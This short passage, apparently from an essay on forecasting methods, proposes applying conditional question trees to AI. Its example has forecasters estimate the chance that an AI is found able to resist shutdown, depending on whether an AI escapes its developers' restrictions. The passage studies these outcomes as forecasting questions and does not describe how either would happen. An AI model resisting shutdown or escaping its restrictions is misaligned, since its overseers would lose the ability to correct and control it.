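McCaslin and colleagues suggest trying the method in fields where important questions resolve sooner. A tree about AI could do this if its ultimate question resolved in 2030 and its indicators in 2027 and 2028. For example, forecasters could estimate how likely evaluators are to find by 2030 that an AI can resist being shut down, both if an AI escapes its developers' restrictions in 2027 and if none does. Unlike forecasts about baseball or stolen jewels, these could be scored to test whether people understand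 how one development in AI leads to another.
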